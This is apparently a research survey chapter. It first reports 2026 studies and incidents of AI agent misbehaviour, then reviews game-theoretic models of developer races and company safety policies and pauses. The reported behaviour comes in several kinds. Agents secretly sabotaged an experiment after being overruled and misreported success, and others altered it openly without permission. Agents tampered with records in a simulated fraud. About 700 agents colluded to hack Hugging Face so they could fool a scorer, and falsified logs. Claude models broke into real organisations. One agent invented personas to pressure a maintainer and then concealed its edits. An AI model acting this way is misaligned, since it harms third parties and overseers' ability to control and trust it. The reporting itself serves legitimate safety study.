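Lynch and colleagues also looked for misbehavior in longer simulations, in which the models worked as agents. In one, set at an AI company, an agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to withdraw its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent, and the experiment is about to run.

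Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, Gemini changed the experiment so that it would have no effect, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project leader questioned it closely. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs. Ten other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, but many did so openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team each time.

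The agents were defying the people who had set the task, so neither their secret nor their open interference looks like score-seeking. But Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

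In a simulated fraud, some AI agents did harm by following instructions. The founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to send investors a misleading figure and clean up the company's records, which show a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, DeepSeek V4 in all 20, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In one run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

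The investors lose out in most of these runs, but the agent is pursuing the founder's goal. An agent with no final goal of its own can disregard people outside the conversation simply by giving the user's wishes far more weight than theirs.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to elicit them from particular models. Their figures show that these failures can recur, but not how common they are in ordinary use or which developer has the safest models.

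### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To pass, an agent had to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private records and files.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI and reached a different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

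Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not lead to the flag. Within hours, they found a way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

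The agents attacked a real company to get past a check that OpenAI had not set up. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been communicating for some hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious.

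Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many of them believed they had already ruined their chances of passing by seeing a flag they had not earned, and other agents used this belief to persuade them. This makes their behavior less surprising, even if each wanted only its own passing score.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their stated aim was to trick the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They also showed little interest in hiding their reasoning, where they openly discussed cheating. That makes it less likely that they were secretly pursuing a larger plan, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acts.

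The investigation had serious limits. METR and Redwood could not question the model responsible for most of the activity, and they relied heavily on other AI systems to read the enormous records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without those answers, it is hard to tell whether the behaviour came from a passing fixation on a test or a more general disposition.

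### Incidents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

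The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on each time.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
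- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing its own goal, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had an interest in that conclusion, and planned a review by METR. Its explanation is fairly persuasive for Mythos 5, because the model had been told that nothing was real. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a company was real, although it sometimes reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

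Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is reassuring about how often tests go wrong, but it is weaker evidence of how a model behaves when it meets a real target, because most of the runs probably never involved one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a higher rate in a much smaller set of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

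In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and left messages offering to work with other agents. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American reported that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester also disclosed new cases on the day of AISI's announcement.

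AISI thinks the agents were trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off filters that the public versions of these models have.

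### Score-seeking and instrumental convergence

Score-seeking and instrumental convergence can both be right about the same incident, because score-seeking describes the agents' goal and convergence describes the means they would use to reach it. At Hugging Face, the agents' goal was to pass a test. To do so, they sought information, allies, computing resources and wider access to other systems, all of which would also help with many other goals. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, but a trivial goal was enough to lead them to do it, as the paperclip example suggests.

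The evidence fits convergence less well on survival and lasting power. Some agents at OpenAI ended their own runs to help the others. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to stop focusing on Hugging Face once the attack looked unlikely to help with the test. None of the models in Anthropic's incidents tried to copy itself elsewhere, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their secure environment. We should expect this from systems whose goals end with the task. It is only limited reassurance, though, because developers are giving agents longer tasks, and an agent with a month of work ahead has more reason to protect its position than one with an hour.

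Other results fit neither explanation. The models in the fraud simulation harmed investors by doing what the founder asked, and the Claude models that mislabelled records seem to have been defending moral views. Opus 4.7 and the agents at OpenAI could tell that what they were doing was wrong or that it affected someone real, which is consistent with Dung's point that a system can understand morality without acting on it. But complete indifference would not explain why one OpenAI agent refused to join the attack, or why Anthropic's research model stopped. Most of the other agents behaved more like systems that had some concern for outsiders but gave far more weight to finishing the task.

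Opus 4.7 also shows that a good result on one test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's models since Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in its test, but Opus 4.7, one of those models, continued to attack a company it had recognised as real. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that training can remove one kind of misbehaviour without improving conduct in unfamiliar situations. METR, which had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, wants independent researchers to investigate what motivates such behaviour and how training produces it. They would need access to the models to change the task, remove the score and see whether the agents still behaved the same way.

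## How a race between developers can reduce safety work

Finding out why an AI system misbehaves and retraining it both take time. A developer that takes this time may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races and tested simplified versions on people. They can use the models to identify the conditions under which competition would reduce safety work, but not to establish how real companies behave.

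### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model that much later work cites. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five parts:

- Capability (*c*) is a team's skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Safety (*s*) is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
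- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

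Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose complete safety, each has a half chance of winning, and the winner's AI carries no risk of disaster. If one team then lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. But it also runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts its safety, and the other team has the same reason to do so.

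As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The teams stop at a safety level of 0.75, where the gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005, which equals the loss. The chance of disaster is now 25 per cent, and each team's expected value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. Both teams would have preferred to keep complete safety, but if either did, the other could improve its chance of winning by cutting its own.

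If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = µ / (*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. In the two-team example, if µ were 2, skill would matter enough for both teams to take every precaution. They would also take every precaution if they didn't care which team won.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

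| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to have any chance of winning. In the first row, each team that knows its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability, so the winner's safety level averages 0.5.

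If everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, because above that its rival could win by abandoning all precautions. When enmity is lower, the rival has less to gain from overtaking the leader, so the leader can be more careful. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

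Extra teams usually make disaster more likely, but a larger field can be safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results come from a race in which each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers can watch their rivals and change course, so it matters how people behave when they can see each other's moves.

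### An experiment with human players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe choice.

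Each race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had advanced further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 90 per cent, a player who chose unsafe in half the rounds would run a 45 per cent risk.

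We can work out what a nine-round race would pay on average under three simple patterns of play:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe step against an opponent who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who always play unsafe do much worse than two who always play safe. But the reward for a single unsafe step against a safe opponent hardly depends on the maximum risk, because one step is enough to win the whole prize.

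Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. A separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The small change in the reward for a single unsafe step may help explain the first result.

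The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 people was that players responded to their opponents. When the two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first choices. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with their lead.

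These findings were exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them. Even the response to opponents may not be simple cause and effect, since an opponent's unsafe move could itself be a reply to something the player did earlier. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have acted without one.

The risk also fell only on the player who took it. A developer whose AI might harm everyone would bear only part of the danger it created, so it could be less careful than these players. But unlike the players, it would also have a reason to worry about its rivals' carelessness.

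### Language models as players

The same two researchers helped repeat the game with language models as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and added races with three, four and five companies. Before interpreting the models' choices, they checked whether the models understood the game.

The models often understood only part of the game. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the score or miscalculate what a choice was likely to earn. Some models played differently when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the labels the models used for their answers, even though the rules were the same.

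Some models with similar overall rates of unsafe play differed in how they reacted to an opponent's last move or to being behind. The effect of adding companies depended on the model. The human players had used more varied strategies than the models, which tended towards extremes.

This is poor evidence about human developers, and Pham and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for studying them. It is also weak evidence about how AI systems would handle a real race, because a model choosing "unsafe" due to how the question labels its options doesn't show that it would put speed ahead of safety.

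### When shared danger stops a race

Danger can also slow a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate that the firms can't influence. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster could happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Otherwise, there is no risk.

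The firms care only about profit, which rises with their own capability and falls with their rival's. They can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety does. Suppose safety advances at half of full speed, and each unit of capability adds 2 to the growth of a firm's profit and subtracts 1 from the growth of its rival's.

| Disaster rate | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | they race |
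| from 0.5 to 1 | they may race or pace |
| above 1 | pacing works, and racing everywhere does not |

Both boundaries follow from the profit a firm gives up by slowing down. Racing adds half a unit of capability per unit of time compared with pacing. If both firms race, each gains 0.5 × 2 from its own progress and loses 0.5 × 1 to its rival's, so each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 than if both paced. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, this gain outweighs it, and the firms would race even if they could agree not to. If one firm expects the other to race regardless, slowing down reduces its own profit growth by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it will slow down only if the disaster rate is above 1.

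In the middle range, each firm does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or pacing itself. In one worked example, a leader whose rival always races would earn about 1.5 per cent less by letting the rival catch up than by racing from the start. Both firms would still be better off if they both paced themselves.

This makes the middle range different from a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by attacking even if the other is peaceful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, describes the usual answer to why developers don't stop, which is that if they don't build it, somebody else will. In the middle range, that answer is a good reason to race only for a firm that believes it, and assurance that the other firm will slow down would be enough to persuade such a firm to slow down too.

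Faster safety research helps because a firm gives up less by slowing to match it. If safety research advanced at nine tenths of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Greater patience also helps if the danger grows as firms pull further ahead of safety research, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, riskier stages of a race.

In the high-risk case, competing firms can avoid recklessness, but only if they recognise how great the danger is and are not already too far ahead of safety. If they are too far ahead, they would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they race on, even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing. "Low" risk in this model means low compared with the growth in profits. The firms count a disaster only as the end of their own income, so a risk they consider worth taking could be intolerable to everyone else. Fudenberg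 and Koh note that firms would find it easier to restrain themselves if they also gave weight to other people's losses.

### What makes developers hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to measure the separate incentives to race. His model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would wipe out all three. If they survive, those that reach that second stage earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

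Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan asks how much an extra month would have to lower the total hazard before a laboratory would accept the delay. The total hazard is the danger added up over the whole period, and small values of it are close to probabilities.

| Reason for refusing to wait | Reduction in hazard required for a month's delay |
|---|---|
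| Later profits are worth less than earlier ones | 0.25% |
| The laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds for the industry | a further 0.5% |
| A rival may win the prize | a further 7.5% |
| Total | about 8.3% |

A common rule that set the same pace for all three laboratories would not change any laboratory's chance of winning the prize, and the pace would reflect the danger to all of them. A month's delay would therefore be worthwhile under the rule even if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by only 0.25 per cent. In the main scenario, the racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they finish in 69 months with a 6 per cent chance.

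How much the contest for the prize adds to the risk depends on what else changes, though the table makes it look like nearly the whole problem. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement under the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement. The two causes strengthen each other, because a laboratory that ignores most of the danger is freer to pursue the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the improvement. In a scenario where racing carries a 25 per cent risk, its average share is 44 per cent.

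These figures come from assumptions and a model, not from measurements of the real industry. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. That choice largely determines how big the contest looks in the table. The laboratories in the model also get no benefit from serving customers along the way, and the common rule cuts research on capability to 0.06 per cent of computing power, almost a complete halt.

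Gan's comparison of different kinds of restraint is more useful than his dates. If one laboratory alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

Requiring more safety work lowers the risk much less if the rule does not also limit speed. If all three laboratories had to raise safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing power, they would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if a common rule also controlled the pace. Gan therefore expects voluntary audits, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, to lower the risk without slowing the race.

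All of this assumes that safety research would make progress during a delay. If it did not, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's model the laboratories would not choose to do it and a common rule would not require it. Anyone who wants developers to slow down therefore needs a reason to think that the developers, or somebody else, would use the extra time well.

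In Gan's main scenario, the risk rises with the number of laboratories, from 53 per cent with two to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), using a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed because each firm is trying to be first. Powerful AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues suggest that mergers, limits on resources or a cautious public competitor could help in some circumstances.

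### When customers pay for safety

Competition pushes firms towards whatever wins business, which in some markets is safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several firms that build products on it. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines, so safety training lowers the cost of each sale.

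In Tsoy's model, competition can lead to more safety work than would maximize the industry's combined profit, because an agency that lowers its costs takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two agencies start level, each with a profit of 58, and one does safety work that reduces its mistakes enough to cut its costs by a quarter. With plausible values for the rest of the model, its profit rises by about 28 before paying for the work, and its rival's falls by about 6. If the work costs 25, the agency will do it, even though that is more than the combined gain of about 22.

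The company that provides the language model faces a different incentive. Tsoy finds that it may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits all the agencies but the provider is paid only through the fees it negotiates with them. Suppose the training would cost the provider 6 and save the agencies 10, and the provider would recover half of that saving through higher fees. It would spend 6 to gain 5, so it would not do the training, even though the provider and the agencies together would gain 4.

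In his model, a legal minimum level of safety would raise investment in safety. Strict rules would also reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy analyzes everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can punish a travel agency for a bad answer because they notice it and can go elsewhere. They would find it much harder to notice that a system had learned the wrong goal and behaved well only during tests, and after a takeover they could not switch to a competitor. Demand for reliable products may still lead developers to do research that helps with both problems. But Tsoy expects the developer that trains the underlying model to invest too little, and a dangerous goal would probably arise in that model.

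### The assumptions that decide whether competition hurts

In these models, whether competition reduces safety depends mainly on who a disaster would harm, how large the prize for winning is, and whether rivals can observe each other.

A developer may hold back from building a dangerous system if the system could also harm the developer. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a study of how knowledge about rivals affects risk, mentions an argument that countries have seldom used biological weapons partly because the user might become infected too. But a shared danger deters a developer only if holding back would make the developer safer. If a rival is going to build the same system anyway, the developer faces the danger whether or not it takes part.

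Suppose a firm values winning at 10 and a disaster at −20, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever builds the AI. If the firm stays out while its rival goes ahead, its expected value is 0.4 × −20 = −8. If it joins and has an even chance of winning when there is no disaster, it adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, for a total of −5. The firm therefore does better by joining, though both firms would be better off, at zero, if neither built anything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race in this self-defeating way once the market passes a critical size. *The Suicide Region*, by Tan, uses a related model to explain why the United States and China might speed up their investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe.

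A smaller prize makes such gambles less attractive. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is half of what the whole industry stands to gain at the end. If it were a quarter, racing laboratories would put only about 8 per cent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Halving the advantage of arriving early has almost the same effect. A market is therefore safer when customers can easily switch to a later and better system than when the first developer to arrive keeps everything. A developer that expects its AI to give it lasting control of the economy, or of its rivals, has the strongest reason to neglect safety.

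The models seem to conflict on the effect of developers observing each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information makes the race worse, but Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. The difference comes mostly from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close behind can only influence how much risk they take at the start. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, and each has a reason not to start racing if the other would notice and race too.

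That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the longer its rival takes to find out, the larger the lead it can build. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the risk is low, pacing fails however short the delay. In the middle range of risk, pacing can survive a short delay, but a long enough delay makes it impossible if the danger never rises above a certain level. When the risk is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

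Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes its discoveries about capability immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each bears all the danger its research adds, so they slow to the pace the common rule would set, even without that rule. Publication would work less well in practice, because laboratories would keep some work private or release it late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

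Seeing a rival's choices doesn't always lead to restraint. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could see every move their opponents made, and an opponent's unsafe move was the best predictor of an unsafe move in reply. Developers who watch each other closely could respond the same way, particularly if each takes its rival's latest advance as proof that the rival never meant to slow down.

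## What companies and governments have done under competition

Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, companies don't leave a record of every risky choice. A developer may test a model for less time because a rival is close behind or because its tests have become faster. The most useful evidence comes from documents in which companies mention their rivals, and from what they did when caution meant giving something up.

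### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had gone from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 received six months of testing in 2023, and quotes a current tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, adds that the testing had also become less thorough.

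Eight sources are good evidence that testing got shorter, but the reason is less clear. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report, that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It said it had therefore built automated tests that could keep up, and that it still had experts study some models in more depth.

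Automation can save time without making tests worse, at least for dangers that already have a test. It helps less with unexpected faults, which testers often find only by spending time with a model. OpenAI's explanation and the newspaper's could also both be true, since a company in a close race has a strong reason to release improvements more often.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm more dangerous, and the "Critical" level if it could create new ones. The policy requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one.

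Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

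Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60 per cent. OpenAI could lower its own to 65 per cent and still be more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because anyone OpenAI turned away could already use the rival's model. If another company then released a model whose safeguards stopped only 30 per cent, OpenAI could lower its own again. But if every developer followed the same clause, none could be the first to lower its safeguards.

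This reasoning applies much better to misuse than to misalignment. A person who wants help with an attack needs only one careless company, so a second careless company may add little danger. But each misaligned AI adds its own danger, so OpenAI's safeguards against its own systems are just as useful when a rival has none.

OpenAI described stronger safeguards but did not mention the clause when it explained its decisions about Astra, a powerful new model, in August and September 2026. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

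### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks, in 2023. In the original version, quoted by PC Gamer, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

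Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

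This is stronger evidence than the reports about testing time because a leading developer names competition as its reason for loosening a safety commitment. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do, much as firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk race if they expect others to.

Competition was not the only reason. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had also become more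 interested in growth than in safety, and no single company could take some of the strictest precautions on its own. Meeting the highest security standard proposed by the research organisation RAND, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
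| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | to match them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | to try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | no promise to delay |

The last row is not in Anthropic's own list, but it follows from the others. A close race against a careless rival is also the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The promises therefore apply when a company would give up relatively little by holding back. Anthropic softened this in April 2026 by adding that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

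Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust such promises from AI companies.

The policy's earlier history is more encouraging. Anthropic had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would copy one another's precautions, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version of Anthropic's. In May 2025 Anthropic also introduced stricter protections against chemical and biological misuse, and found that it could do so without waiting for other companies. Competition had not prevented companies from adopting moderately burdensome safeguards.

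### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, a series of break-ins by AI agents led Anthropic and OpenAI to pause some of their training. Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and disclosed two steps it had taken earlier in the year. OpenAI described its own response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

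| 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | It threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was learning to fool its graders |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks, for about a month | It was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and had trained on some models' private reasoning by accident |
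| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks, for several weeks, and hacking tests by outside partners | Its models' break-ins at real organisations |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model gained limited access to the internet |
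| September | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

Some of these steps were narrower than headlines suggested. Anthropic stopped only the higher-risk tasks, although Nolan (2026) described it as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause in advanced training. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks but did not announce a halt to training.

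### Whether the pauses came before harm

OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's August pause both followed attacks on real organisations. The September pause followed an escape that OpenAI said it had contained. In February and April, Anthropic acted on warning signs it had found in its own training, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. The delay to Astra was also partly preventive, because that model was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

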